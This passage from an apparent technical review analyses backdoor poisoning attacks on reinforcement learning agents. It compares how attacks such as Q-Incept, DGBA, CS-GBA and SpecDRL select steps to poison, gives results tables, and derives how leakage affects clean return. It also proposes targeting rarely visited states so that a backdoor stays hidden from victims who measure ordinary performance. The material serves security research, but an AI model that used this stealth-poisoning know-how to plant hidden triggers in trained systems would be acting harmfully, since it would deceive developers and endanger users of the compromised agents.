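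- If *s*′ is the current state, F compares the action only with its alternatives, much like an advantage.

The researchers describe F as approximating how close each action is to optimal, which best fits a benchmark computed from the current state alone. But with that benchmark and two actions, no correct move could score above 0.28, and the researchers describe looking for steps with high positive scores. At the last moment of the paddle game, for example, where the two actions' values differ by 8, the softmax would choose the better action, moving right, 99.97% of the time. The average would almost equal that action's value, so moving right would score only +0.003, while staying still would score about −8. A benchmark averaged over all visited states fits better with looking for high positive scores, and it is also the most literal reading of the formula's subscript, but which benchmark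 the researchers meant remains an open question.

### Why very good and very bad steps are both useful

Suppose the benchmark is 5 and an episode has three steps. The attacker gives each step a weight of e raised to the absolute value of its score. The probability of drawing a step first is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights.

| What the agent did | Q̂ | F | Weight | Probability | Change if chosen |
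|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught the ball | 8 | +3 | 20.1 | 84% | Target action, highest reward |
| Made a poor move | 4 | −1 | 2.7 | 11% | Same action, lowest reward |
| Made a routine move | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4% | Same action, lowest reward |

The first step would have the same 84% chance if its score were −3. A very bad step is useful because the agent learns by comparing actions. If the agent made a bad move other than the target action, the attacker leaves the move unchanged, adds the trigger and sets the reward to the minimum. Across many episodes, the poisoned steps show the target action leading to success and other actions leading to failure. A routine step adds little to this contrast.

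A bad step is less useful if the bad move was the target action itself. Rathbun and colleagues note that bad steps help only when the agent took a different action, but their algorithm doesn't exclude steps where it took the target action. If the attacker draws one of those, the target action gets the highest reward but is followed by a real bad outcome, which works against the backdoor.

Rathbun and colleagues sampled the steps to poison, rather than taking those with the most extreme scores, so that the poisoned steps would still cover a wide range of states. This matters because their test of attack success covers every state in an episode. Sampling probably also makes the attack less vulnerable to errors in the network Q̂, since the most extreme scores may be the least accurate.

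In a long episode, high-scoring steps make up a much smaller share of the draws than the three-step example suggests. Suppose 990 steps have a score of 0 and ten have a score of 3. Each of the ten is 20 times as likely to be drawn as any one of the others, but the others are so numerous that the ten account for only about 17% of first draws. That is still far more than the 1% they would get under uniform poisoning, but far less than the 100% they would get if the attacker always took the top scores.

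How strongly the rule favours extreme steps also depends on the size of the rewards, so it may favour them strongly on one task and hardly at all on another. If every reward in the three-step example were ten times larger, the scores would be 30, 10 and 0, and the rule would choose the first step almost every time. If every reward were ten times smaller, the probabilities would be 39%, 32% and 29%, which is close to choosing at random. An attacker could correct for this by dividing the scores by a constant before applying the softmax, but the rule in the paper doesn't include one.

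### How this differs from attack value

Attack value depends only on the state. At the last moment of the paddle game, it is 8 whether the agent catches or misses the ball. F also depends on the agent's action, so a catch and a miss at that moment get different scores, and the attacker edits them differently.

BadRL's attacker looks for states where the target action would do harm, while Q-Incept's looks for steps with a good outcome that can be credited to the target action or a bad one that can be blamed on its alternatives. Q-Incept's score doesn't depend on whether the target action would have caused harm at that step, and relabelling keeps any such harm out of the recorded episode.

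Rathbun and colleagues didn't compare Q-Incept with BadRL, partly because BadRL had often done worse than TrojDRL in their earlier experiments once they removed its optimised trigger. Their results therefore don't show how much better F is than attack value for choosing steps. Relabelling seems to matter more than sampling, since Q-Incept's success rate on one task stayed below 5% without relabelling.

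### Results on seven tasks

The researchers tested Q-Incept on four Atari games and three other tasks. In CAGE-2, the agent defends a simulated computer network. In Highway Merge, it drives a car in traffic, and in Safety Car, it steers a simulated robot car to a goal. They trained five agents for each attack and poisoning rate, and averaged the results over 100 episodes.

They also restricted TrojDRL and SleeperNets to rewards within the range seen so far, a limit that neither attack was designed for. The table shows average success rates in percent, with standard deviations after the ±. The last two columns compare the clean return under Q-Incept with that of an agent trained without poisoning.

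| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | Clean return, Q-Incept | Clean return, no poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100 ± 0 | 55.6 ± 39.3 | 22.5 ± 20.7 | 18,381 | 17,322 |
| | 0.1% | 100 ± 0 | 20.0 ± 4.4 | 15.4 ± 3.1 | 17,749 | |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 4.4 ± 9.9 | 392 | 380 |
| | 0.1% | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 45.9 ± 9.2 | 44.0 ± 10.6 | 438 | |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100 ± 0 | 11.3 ± 6.9 | 13.5 ± 4.5 | 583 | 629 |
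| | 0.1% | 60.1 ± 46.1 | 42.7 ± 41.4 | 48.9 ± 30.3 | 457 | |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 99.3 ± 0.4 | 461 | 477 |
| | 0.05% | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 99.1 ± 0.5 | 456 | |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2 ± 15.1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 5.6 ± 7.7 | −45.5 | −45.2 |
| | 0.5% | 30.6 ± 15.0 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | −44.2 | |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6 ± 23.3 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 1.2 ± 0.7 | 14.9 | 15.2 |
| | 7.5% | 53.0 ± 25.6 | 1.5 ± 0.8 | 3.3 ± 3.6 | 14.9 | |
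| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100 ± 0 | 87.0 ± 29.1 | 54.0 ± 2.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| | 0.05% | 100 ± 0 | 84.0 ± 13.5 | 53.4 ± 9.5 | 11.5 | |

At the higher of the two rates, Q-Incept succeeded every time on five of the seven tasks. Its lead is clearest on Q\*bert, where it also succeeded every time at the lower rate, and on CAGE-2, where the other attacks almost always failed. Breakout is little use for comparing the attacks, because even TrojDRL succeeded more than 99% of the time.

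The result on Pacman at 0.1% is much weaker. With only five agents, a standard deviation of 46 points suggests that the backdoor worked well in some and barely at all in others. Q-Incept's average was 11 points higher than TrojDRL's, too small a gap to mean much when results vary this widely. Q-Incept's average clean return was also 27% below that of an unpoisoned agent, while agents under the other two attacks averaged 585 and 712. Unpoisoned agents varied widely too, with a standard deviation of 237, so the drop may be partly chance. Still, it is hard to agree with Rathbun and colleagues that Q-Incept's clean return was better than or comparable to the other attacks' on every task.

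SleeperNets and TrojDRL sometimes did worse when they poisoned more steps. On Frogger, their success rates fell from about 45% to below 5% as the poisoning rate tripled. This suggests that the limited rewards made these attacks unreliable. If so, their scores are a poor guide to how well random or evenly spaced steps would work with Q-Incept's other features.

### Why some tasks resist the attack

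As with the bitcoin trader, Rathbun and colleagues suggest that a task is easier to poison when single actions matter less. In Breakout, the target action was to do nothing, which is often harmless. In Safety Car, it was to accelerate, which the robot does weakly. But in Frogger, it was to move down, which can end the game if done at the wrong moment.

Relabelling should remove some of this difficulty, because the poisoned record doesn't show the harm the target action would have done. But the agent still learns from clean steps that moving down at the wrong moment is dangerous, and a screen with a small trigger in the corner looks almost the same as one without it. The network may therefore need more poisoned examples before it treats the two screens differently.

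The researchers are less sure why CAGE-2 was difficult. They suspect the causes are that it has too many possible actions and that the target action, doing nothing, is a poor choice in every state. The attacker relabelled about half of the poisoned steps on most tasks, but on CAGE-2 the share rose to about 87% by the end of training. They take this to mean that good and bad actions differed more in value there, and that the agent increasingly chose the good ones. At a higher poisoning rate of 1.5%, all five agents took the target action every time.

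For Highway Merge, they give three reasons. The task has only positive rewards, so the attacker can't penalise the agent for ignoring the trigger. Agents also learn the task very quickly, and a crash ends the episode immediately. The lack of penalties can't be enough on its own, because Q\*bert's rewards never fell below zero either and Q-Incept succeeded there every time.

Poor Q-value estimates probably account for most of the shortfall on Highway Merge. Training there lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with 15 million on Q\*bert, so the attacker had little time to learn an accurate Q̂. When Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a Q network that they had fully trained in advance, the average success rate rose from 62% to 93% at the same 10% poisoning rate, even though the rewards were still positive and crashes still ended the episode. The experiment doesn't show whether better estimates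 helped more by improving the choice of steps or by preventing the attacker from relabelling the wrong ones. To train such a network in advance, an attacker would need access to the clean environment, a requirement that Rathbun and colleagues criticised in BadRL.

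## Other ways to rank states: surprise, advantage, return and optimisation

BadRL and Q-Incept both need estimates of each action's value to rank steps, and poor estimates can lead them to choose worse steps. Other attacks rank steps by quantities that many learning algorithms already compute: how far an outcome differed from the prediction, how much better an action did than expected, and how much reward followed.

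### Three related scores

Suppose a value network predicts V(*s*ₜ) at step *t*. The agent then receives the reward *r*ₜ and reaches a new state with a prediction of its own. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the gap between the two predictions once the reward is counted:

δₜ = *r*ₜ + γV(*s*ₜ₊₁) − V(*s*ₜ)

A positive error means that the step went better than predicted, and a negative one means that it went worse. The return-to-go is another name for the return from step *t*. Training algorithms often estimate the advantage by adding up TD errors:

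Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the estimate gives to later timesteps. The estimate equals the TD error at λ = 0 and the return-to-go minus V(*s*ₜ) at λ = 1. Pan and Schölkopf describe the true advantage as the causal effect of an action on the return, which separates the agent's skill from its luck. An estimate from a single episode mixes skill and luck.

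These scores can differ sharply from attack value. At the last moment in the paddle game, a well-trained agent moves right and catches the ball, as its value network predicted. The TD error and the advantage are both close to 0, while the attack value is 8. If the agent makes a rare mistake and stays still, both scores fall to about −8, but the attack value stays at 8. If the game occasionally awarded a random bonus whatever the agent did, the bonus would produce a large TD error in a state where the attack value may be zero.

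Return-to-go is high at any step followed by a lot of reward, even if the agent's choice made no difference. In an episode that ends with a catch, the steps just before the catch have almost the same return-to-go as the catch itself.

A fourth option is to estimate how far altering a step would move the policy. Advantage gives a rough estimate, because actor-critic methods scale each step's effect on the policy by its advantage. To get a better estimate, the attacker has to simulate the victim's update.

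### Ranking by advantage on a real robot

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, used advantage to attack a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers with a camera and a laser distance sensor. The attacker wanted the robot to turn left, turn right, drive straight or stop when it saw the trigger, a printed patch on the floor. The researchers trained the policies in a simulator and tested them on the physical robot.

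Their attack, DGBA, starts with a policy that already navigates well and continues training it for 200 rounds. In each round:

1. The agent collects 2,048 steps, and PPO computes their advantages with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.
2. The attacker ranks the steps by the absolute value of the advantage and selects the top 5%, or 102 steps.
3. PPO updates the policy on all 2,048 steps, without any triggers.
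4. The attacker adds newly generated patches to the 102 selected images and trains the policy directly to produce the target action on them.

This adds up to about 20,400 poisoned steps. The fourth item gives the attacker more power than the paper's threat model allows, because under that model the attacker can only add triggers to training data. It also weakens the argument for ranking by advantage. Huang and colleagues chose advantage because steps with large advantages contribute most to PPO's update, but here PPO doesn't train on the triggered images, and the attacker's separate update doesn't use the advantage.

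The ranking helped anyway. The table shows the results of changing one part of the attack at a time. Clean success is the share of trials in which the robot reached its goal with no patch present. An unpoisoned policy scored 91.1%.

| Version of DGBA | ASR | Clean success |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack, top 5% | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| Random 5% | 51.6% | 90.2% |
| One fixed patch | 43.4% | 86.0% |
| No variation in the patch's size, lighting and so on | 56.7% | 88.5% |
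| Top 10% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Top 15% | 89.4% | 81.6% |

The attack did 32 percentage points worse when random selection replaced the ranking, a large drop, although the results come without standard deviations. Tripling the budget improved the attack by only six points and made the robot noticeably worse at its normal task.

The reward function may explain this. The robot earns at most 0.22 per step, while a collision carries a penalty of 1 and ends the episode, which loses the robot up to about 22 in discounted future reward. The largest advantages should therefore come just before an unexpected collision, when an obstacle is nearby. Attack value would also be high there, so the two scores may have matched more closely on this task than in the paddle game.

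There is no sign that ranking by advantage picked out better steps than ranking by attack value. With the same 5% budget, BadRL reached a success rate of 57.0% using a fixed trigger, compared with 43.4% for DGBA using a fixed patch. The two attacks differ in other ways, but DGBA seems to beat BadRL only when its patches vary. TrojDRL reached 34.5% and SleeperNets 21.3%. Huang and colleagues describe SleeperNets as selecting critical states, but it draws steps at random.

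### Ranking by surprise in a fixed dataset

An attacker targeting offline reinforcement learning has the whole dataset before training starts, so they can score every transition. But BAFFLE, an attack that Gong and colleagues published in 2024, poisons a random 10%. *CS-GBA* poisons the 5% with the largest absolute TD errors.

The attacker first trains a private Q network on the clean data until it converges, then scores each transition:

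|δ| = | *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*) |

Here *s*′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. In each selected transition, the attacker sets one feature of the state to its 95th percentile, which serves as the trigger. The attacker also replaces the action with a nearby one that the Q network rates as worse, and raises the reward. (The text sets the reward to the maximum, while the pseudocode uses the 75th percentile of the rewards in the dataset.)

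The idea comes from prioritised experience replay, a 2015 training method that replays surprising transitions more often because the agent has more to learn from them. It's less obvious why choosing surprising transitions should help an attacker. If the Q network were exactly right and the environment deterministic, |δ| would be zero everywhere, even for terrible moves, because Q(*s*, *a*) would already reflect their low return. With a converged network, a large error therefore mostly marks a transition that the network predicts badly. The attacker also computes the error before altering the state, action and reward, and the altered transition that the victim learns from may be much more or much less surprising.

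The researchers tested the rule on three simulated robots: Walker2d (which walks on two legs), HalfCheetah (which runs) and Hopper (which hops on one leg). They compared the top 5% with a random 5%, using the same trigger and altered actions for both. The victim was CQL, an offline algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions unlike those in the data. The table shows how much of its clean return each agent lost when the trigger appeared, as a percentage calculated from the reported scores.

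| Trigger shown | Walker2d, random | Walker2d, ranked | HalfCheetah, random | HalfCheetah, ranked | Hopper, random | Hopper, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 steps | 15 | 87 | 31 | 39 | 48 | 98 |
| Every 20 steps | 6 | 8 | 16 | 22 | 14 | 29 |
| Every 50 steps | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 steps in a row | 22 | 42 | 1 | 2 | 17 | 32 |
| 10 steps in a row | 41 | 48 | 2 | 4 | 24 | 36 |
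| 20 steps in a row | 48 | 48 | 2 | 8 | 25 | 35 |

Ranking by TD error almost always did more damage than random selection, but the gap depended heavily on the trigger's timing. On Walker2d, the gap was 72 percentage points when the trigger appeared every 10 steps and two points when it appeared every 20.

One possible reason is that the robots in Walker2d and Hopper can fall over. A robot that can recover from a bad action every 20 steps may be unable to recover from one every 10, and it earns no more reward after a fall. A slightly stronger backdoor could therefore make the robot fall and look far more effective than it is. HalfCheetah's episodes don't end in a fall, and its gaps were all 8 points or less. Because the experiment measured lost return instead of how often the agent obeyed the trigger, it can't show how much better the agents learned the backdoor.

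The researchers also tried poisoning the next 5% of transitions, those ranked between the top 5% and the top 10%. Poisoning the top 5% did more damage in 13 of 18 comparisons. On HalfCheetah with a trigger every 10 steps, poisoning the next 5% left the agent with a return of 3,345, about the same as random selection's 3,310. On Hopper with a trigger every 20 steps, the next 5% did more damage than the top 5%, leaving a return of 810 compared with 1,377. Poisoning the full top 10% cut Hopper's clean return from 1,941 to 937.

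The full CS-GBA attack usually did more damage than BAFFLE with half the budget. On Walker2d with CQL and a trigger every 10 steps, it cut the return to 452, compared with 1,336 for BAFFLE. When random selection replaced the ranking, CS-GBA left the return at 2,972, so in this case it beat BAFFLE only with the ranking. But CS-GBA's trigger and altered actions also differ from BAFFLE's, and comparing the full attacks doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the ranking.

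The reasoning behind the ranking applies to victims that learn by reducing TD errors, but some offline agents instead treat a recorded episode as a sequence and learn to predict the next action, as a language model predicts the next word. *TrojanTO* (2026) found that existing backdoor attacks, which typically manipulate rewards, were largely ineffective against such models.

### Combining surprise with return

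SpecDRL, an outer-loop attack presented at ICML in 2026, uses both return-to-go and TD error to select which timesteps to poison. Its paper, *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the attack achieves a success rate of nearly 100% across 12 Atari games, preserves normal performance, and implants the backdoor faster.

Combining the two scores could suit an attacker who, like Q-Incept's, wants to link the target action to success. Return-to-go alone would favour long stretches of successful play, and TD error alone would pick up failures and lucky accidents as well as successes. Steps that score highly on both would tend to be those where something unexpected happened and a lot of reward followed. How strongly SpecDRL favours such steps depends on how it weighs the two scores, which the abstract does not specify.

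SpecDRL's success rate is weak evidence about the selection rule alone, because SpecDRL also hides the trigger in parts of the observation to which the agent is least sensitive and sets rewards so that the value estimates stay nearly consistent. Uniform poisoning has also reached 99% or more on several Atari games, so a useful comparison would need a poisoning budget small enough that random selection starts to fail.

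### Letting an optimiser find the steps

Before these rankings appeared, some researchers had treated poisoning as an optimisation problem. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who can change only the rewards in a fixed dataset. The attack plants no trigger, so the victim learns the attacker's policy and follows it all the time.

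The attacker looks for the smallest change in rewards that makes the target action better than every alternative, by a margin ε, in every state:

minimise ‖*r* − *r*⁰‖ subject to Q(*s*, target action) ≥ Q(*s*, *a*) + ε

Here *r*⁰ is the list of original rewards and *r* is the altered list. The number of altered steps depends on how the attacker measures the size of the change. Suppose the attacker can either raise one reward by 2 or raise two rewards by 1 each. The L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares, is 2 for the first option and 1.41 for the second, so minimising it favours spreading the change out. The L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is 2 for both. Spreading the change does not reduce the L1 norm, so the optimiser concentrates the change on the rewards where each unit has the most effect.

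In one maze, the L1 attack changed only 12 of 124 rewards and sent the agent to a different exit. In a simulation of a moving vehicle, it changed 10 of 400 rewards and redirected the vehicle to a new destination. In another maze, changing a single reward was enough to make the agent take a short route through two cells, each with a 10-point penalty, instead of a longer, safer route. The optimiser increased the reward for moving up in the goal cell. The agent could keep collecting this reward forever once it arrived, so arriving sooner became worth the penalties.

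Ranking states by attack value would never have selected that step, because every action in the goal cell originally earned nothing and so its attack value was zero. The best reward to change was in a harmless state far from the decision the attacker wanted to influence. A backdoor attacker has less freedom, since the altered rewards have to train the agent to respond to a trigger. Still, the example shows that the state where a mistake does the most damage isn't always the best place to alter the data.

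The paper also proves that the total change in rewards needed for the attack depends on how bad the target policy is. Let Δ be the largest gap, over all states, between the values of the best other action and the target action, plus the margin ε. With the L1 norm and γ = 0.9, if each combination of state and action appears once, the total change is at least 0.05Δ and at most 0.95Δ times the number of transitions. For 124 transitions, the upper limit is more than 2,000 times the lower one, so the limits give only a rough estimate of the total. But both rise in proportion to Δ, which is essentially the highest attack value in the environment. This supports the earlier point that poisoning a state where the target action does great harm also requires large changes in rewards.

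The optimiser needs the complete dataset and the victim's learning method. When the agent is still learning, the attacker doesn't have the future data, and the problem is usually too large to solve exactly. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020; presented at ICLR 2021), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, therefore split the problem into when to attack and how to attack. Their method also plants no trigger. It aims either to ruin the agent's performance or to teach it a policy the attacker chose in advance.

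The attacker sees each batch of experience before the agent learns from it, and can alter at most *C* batches during training, each by no more than a fixed amount. For each batch, the attacker imitates the learning algorithm to estimate how far an alteration of the allowed size would shift the policy, and attacks when the shift would be large. An attacker who can't see the policy first has to estimate it from the agent's behaviour. This rule selects whole batches instead of individual steps. A large shift isn't necessarily harmful, so a second part of the method works out how to alter the batch to move the policy in the direction the attacker wants.

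Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, chose the state in which the agent should misbehave and left the optimiser to work out how to get there. The attacker makes tiny changes to a share of the training images, without touching any rewards or actions. The changes minimise

1 − cos(training gradient, attacker's gradient)

A gradient is the direction in which an update moves the network's weights. When the two gradients point the same way, ordinary training also makes the target action more likely in the chosen state, even if the agent never visits that state during training.

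In the submarine game Seaquest, the attacker altered 25% of the training images by at most 8 colour levels out of 255. Agents taught to move left in the target state did so with a probability of 93%, and those taught to move down did so with a probability of 66%, but their average clean scores fell from 1,696 to 948 and 858 respectively. Teaching agents to move up and right worked 88% of the time without lowering the score. Foley and colleagues suggest that this was easier because normal agents already moved up and right there, while firing.

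They also tried a proper trigger, a faint pattern of vertical lines over a quarter of the screen. On Breakout, altering 5% of the images made the agents choose the target action with at least 97% probability in 1,024 varied states. However, the attacker needs the victim's network weights. When they computed the changes on a different agent, the attack failed even when they altered every training image.

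### What each score requires

Attack value is the only score below that an inner-loop attacker can use. The table lists the earliest point at which an attacker can compute each score, and notes where an attack uses it later than that.

| Score | What the attacker needs | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Attack value (BadRL) | Q estimates from a clean simulator | Before the step |
| How well the action turned out (Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues) | Q estimates learned from the victim's data, and the action taken | After the episode, as used |
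| Absolute TD error (*CS-GBA*) | Q network, reward and next state | After the step; CS-GBA ranks a fixed dataset |
| Absolute advantage (DGBA, Huang and colleagues) | Rewards and the victim's value network | After the agent collects a batch of steps |
| Return-to-go (part of SpecDRL) | All later rewards in the episode | After the episode |
| Expected shift in the policy (Sun and colleagues) | The batch, the learning algorithm, and the policy or an imitation of it | After each batch, before the update |
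| Gradient alignment, which shapes the changes instead of ranking steps (Foley and colleagues) | The batch and the victim's network weights | After each batch, before the update |
| Smallest change in rewards (Ma, Sun and colleagues) | The full dataset and the learning algorithm | Only on a fixed dataset |

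## How the choice of states affects clean return, and the case for rarely visited states

The scores described so far rank steps by how much they help the backdoor, but the choice of states also affects the agent's clean return, which an attacker has to protect. The main danger is leakage, where the trained agent sometimes takes the target action in states without the trigger. A triggered screen looks almost the same as a clean one, so a network that learns to stay still on triggered screens may also stay still a little more often on clean ones.

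How much harm a leak does depends on where it happens. As Kalra and colleagues note, accelerating may make no difference on a straight road, but in a sharp curve it can take a car into situations its training data never covered, where one error leads to more.

### What leakage costs

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result that makes it possible to calculate this cost. Their performance difference lemma compares the returns of any two policies. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives a version for episodes of fixed length without discounting:

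return of π′ − return of π = expected sum of A(*s*, *a*) over the steps that π′ takes

A is the advantage under π, but the states and actions are the ones that π′ produces. For the proof, let V be the value under π. On average, the advantage of a step is the reward plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. When these are added up over an episode, the value of every state after the first cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the total reward that π′ earned minus V at the start, and V at the start is the return of π.

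Now let π be the optimal policy. Let π′ be a leaky copy of it that takes the target action with probability e(*s*) in each clean state *s*. The best action has an advantage of 0, and the target action has an advantage of −V_A(*s*), where V_A is the attack value. The lemma then gives:

expected loss per episode = expected sum of e(*s*) × V_A(*s*) over the steps that the leaky agent takes

This sum is exact no matter how many mistakes the agent makes. Attack value covers only a single wrong action, but the sum includes every state the leaky agent reaches. If one leak puts the paddle out of position, the sum also includes the more dangerous states that follow.

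The table applies the formula to the paddle game, with 10% leakage in one kind of state at a time, on the assumption that leaks don't change how many steps an episode spends in each kind of state. The last column is the damage from showing the trigger once, which equals the attack value, divided by the return lost to leakage per episode.

| Where the agent leaks | Steps per episode | Attack value | Cost of 10% leakage | Damage from one trigger ÷ cost |
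|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far | 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Ball near | 9 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.1 |
| Last moment | 1 | 8 | 0.8 | 10 |

A single leak at the last moment lowers clean return 80 times as much as one when the ball is far away. But the last moment comes only once per episode, so the same rate of leakage lowers clean return slightly less there than in the other states. The trigger is more effective in states with high attack value, but each leak there is also more harmful. Leaks happen less often if the agent rarely visits those states.

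Attack value does not affect the ratio in the last column, because it raises the damage and the loss of clean return by the same factor. If the attacker plans to show the trigger once per episode, the ratio depends only on the number of visits and the leakage rate, and the rarest kind of state has the best ratio. Showing the trigger at every opportunity does more damage in common states, which makes the ratio 10 in all three rows.

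### Clean return with and without selection

Researchers generally report clean return instead of leakage, and clean return can fall for reasons other than leakage. The bonus rewards on poisoned steps may teach the agent to take a detour, as in the two-route environment described earlier. The agent may also have less clean data to learn from, as in the *BAFFLE* (2022) preprint, where each poisoned step replaces a clean one.

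The SleeperNets experiments allow a rough comparison between BadRL, which poisons dangerous states, and the weak version of TrojDRL. Rathbun and colleagues ran both attacks on the same budgets, with three training runs each and a plain trigger for BadRL. On Breakout, both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, but clean return was 84% of normal under BadRL and 98% under TrojDRL. That would be expected if poisoning dangerous states causes leaks there. However, the standard deviations were 7 and 12 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

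The result reversed on Car Racing, where agents kept 98% of their normal return under BadRL and 27% under TrojDRL. However, BadRL's attack success rate was only 44%, compared with 73% for TrojDRL, so its agents may have kept their clean return partly because they learned less of the backdoor. On the TurtleBot3, where Huang and colleagues changed only the selection rule, ranking by advantage lowered clean success by about one percentage point compared with random selection. These results don't establish whether selection helps or harms clean return in general.

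### The case for rarely visited states

The loss formula suggests a different rule, poisoning states that the agent seldom visits. Clean return would hardly depend on the agent's actions there, even if the backdoor leaked often. If a state comes up once in 100 episodes and has an attack value of 20, 10% leakage lowers clean return by only 0.02 per episode.

The backdoor might also last longer in such states. Between poisoned steps, the agent keeps training on clean ones, and each clean visit to a state trains it to avoid a harmful target action there. Because triggered and clean screens share the same network weights, this also weakens the response to the trigger. In the policy-gradient formula that Kakade and Langford analyse, the size of an update depends on how often the agent visits the state. If the policy stores its preferences for each state separately, the push against a leak is proportional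 to:

visits × e(*s*) × (1 − e(*s*)) × V_A(*s*)

When leakage is low, this is almost the same as the state's contribution to the loss. Ordinary training therefore acts most strongly on the leaks that contribute most to the loss, and does little to reduce leaks in states that the agent rarely reaches.

Kakade and Langford show how little an agent may learn in states it rarely visits. In their two-state example, the agent initially spends 20% of its time in one state. As it learns to collect more reward in the other, this share falls as low as one in 10 million, and progress almost stops for a long time. They conclude that return is insensitive to improvements in unlikely states. They saw this as a problem for the person training the agent, but it would help an attacker who wants to change the agent's behavior in those states without noticeably lowering clean return.

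Because of rarely visited states, a backdoor can also do poorly under the formal definition of stealth while barely changing clean return. In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues average the change in value over all states equally. Suppose a game has 1,000 states, the trained agent almost never reaches 600 of them, and the backdoor lowers the value of only those states, by 2 each. The average change is 1.2, which may be large, but a victim who measures the agent's score in ordinary play would see almost no difference.

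### The nearest existing attack

No published backdoor attack appears to select its steps by visit counts or novelty. The closest method is a poisoning attack without a trigger by Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker alters a fixed dataset to make the trained agent perform badly all the time:

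1. Group similar combinations of state and action into clusters, and give each cluster a label.
2. Cut the recordings into short sequences, usually five steps long, and merge consecutive repeats of the same label. A long stretch of straight driving then counts as a single unit.
3. Count how often each resulting pattern occurs, and select the rarest ones until the budget runs out.
4. Change the states and actions in those sequences by up to 5%, so that they turn into common patterns.

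Altering 1% of the data cut the agents' return by 83% on average across four tasks and four learning algorithms. On Walker2d with CQL, the return fell from 3,132 to 438. Zhou and colleagues also tried selecting sequences at random and by their Q-values, and report that altering the rarest sequences did more damage. They suggest that high-value sequences are often common, so the agent learns them reliably even if an attacker alters a few.

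This only seems to contradict the claim that clean return hardly depends on rare states. Zhou and colleagues select patterns that are rare in the recordings, whereas the loss formula uses how often the trained agent visits a state. For example, turning may be rare in driving recordings, but a car that hasn't learned to turn will leave the road at the first bend.

Their theory measures this gap with a ratio. For each state-action pair, it divides how often the target policy (here, the policy the victim wants to learn) would visit the pair by how often the pair occurs in the data, then takes the largest result. If bends make up 10% of a good driver's steps but only 1% of the recordings, the ratio there is 10. A backdoor attacker who relied on counts from the recordings could poison steps the agent often needs. Replacing those steps would also remove some of the agent's few clean examples of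 them.

An attacker therefore needs states that the finished agent rarely visits. Early in training, an agent rarely reaches the last level of a game because it keeps losing first, but a competent agent may reach it in every episode. Kakade and Langford make a similar point about learning, that an agent may need to improve in states it is unlikely to visit now in order to get a near-optimal return later.

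Leakage in other states can also make a rare state common. Suppose the agent reaches the state with an attack value of 20 in 1% of episodes when it plays well, but leakage elsewhere raises that to 50%. The average return lost to 10% leakage in that state then rises from 0.02 per episode to 1.

### Too few visits to learn from

Rare states may not come up often enough to use the whole poisoning budget. For example, if the budget is 0.003% of training and the selected states make up less than that, the attacker can't use it all even by poisoning every visit. Poisoning every visit would also leave the agent with no clean examples for learning the right action in those states.

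But states don't have to be that rare to limit the harm from leakage. The last moment in the paddle game makes up 1% of steps, so with the same budget the attacker would poison only one visit in 333. The difficulty arises only when the selected states' share of steps approaches the poisoning rate.

Visits are also hard to count when an agent sees camera images or continuous sensor readings. The agent may never observe exactly the same state twice, so the attacker has to decide which states to count together. This choice affected Zhou and colleagues' attack on Walker2d, which reduced the return by 78% with six clusters, 86% with eight and 80% with ten. A rule based on novelty would also tend to use up the poisoning budget early, because nearly every state is new at the start of training.

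Small samples make value estimates unreliable too. Suppose the return after a given action has a standard deviation of 5. An average over 10,000 attempts is typically wrong by about 0.05, while an average over 25 attempts is typically wrong by about 1. Attack value is the difference between two such averages, so with 25 attempts at each action its typical error is about 1.4. If the attacker ranks thousands of rare states this way, many will rank near the top because of estimation errors. An attacker who uses only visit counts avoids this problem, but doesn't know whether the target action would do any harm in the selected states.

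The victim's value network is also trained on few examples of what follows a rare state, so its estimate of the advantage on a poisoned step may be far off. An error of 2 or 3 could outweigh a poisoned reward of 1, at least on a single visit.

### Will the agent obey elsewhere?

A backdoor learned in unusual states may fail in ordinary ones. *Fox in the Henhouse* contains a cautionary result, although it concerns harmless moments rather than rare ones. In the main version of the attack, the attacker starts the trigger moves at random moments during training. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a network to choose the moments, rewarding it when the victim obeyed and penalising it for each use of the trigger.

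The victim generally obeyed more than 80% of the time during training. In tests of the trained agents on Pong, the success rate was between 12% and 26%, depending on the learning algorithm and network type. The researchers explain that the selection network had found moments when the victim could obey without harming its own performance. The victim had apparently learned little about obeying at other times.

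Selection may not explain all of the failure. With random timing, the attack with one of the same combinations of algorithm and network succeeded between 14.5% and 67% of the time, depending on the moves used for the trigger and target behaviour. Its 26% success rate with learned timing falls within that range. Still, the gap between training and testing shows that success in the selected states can be a poor guide to success elsewhere.

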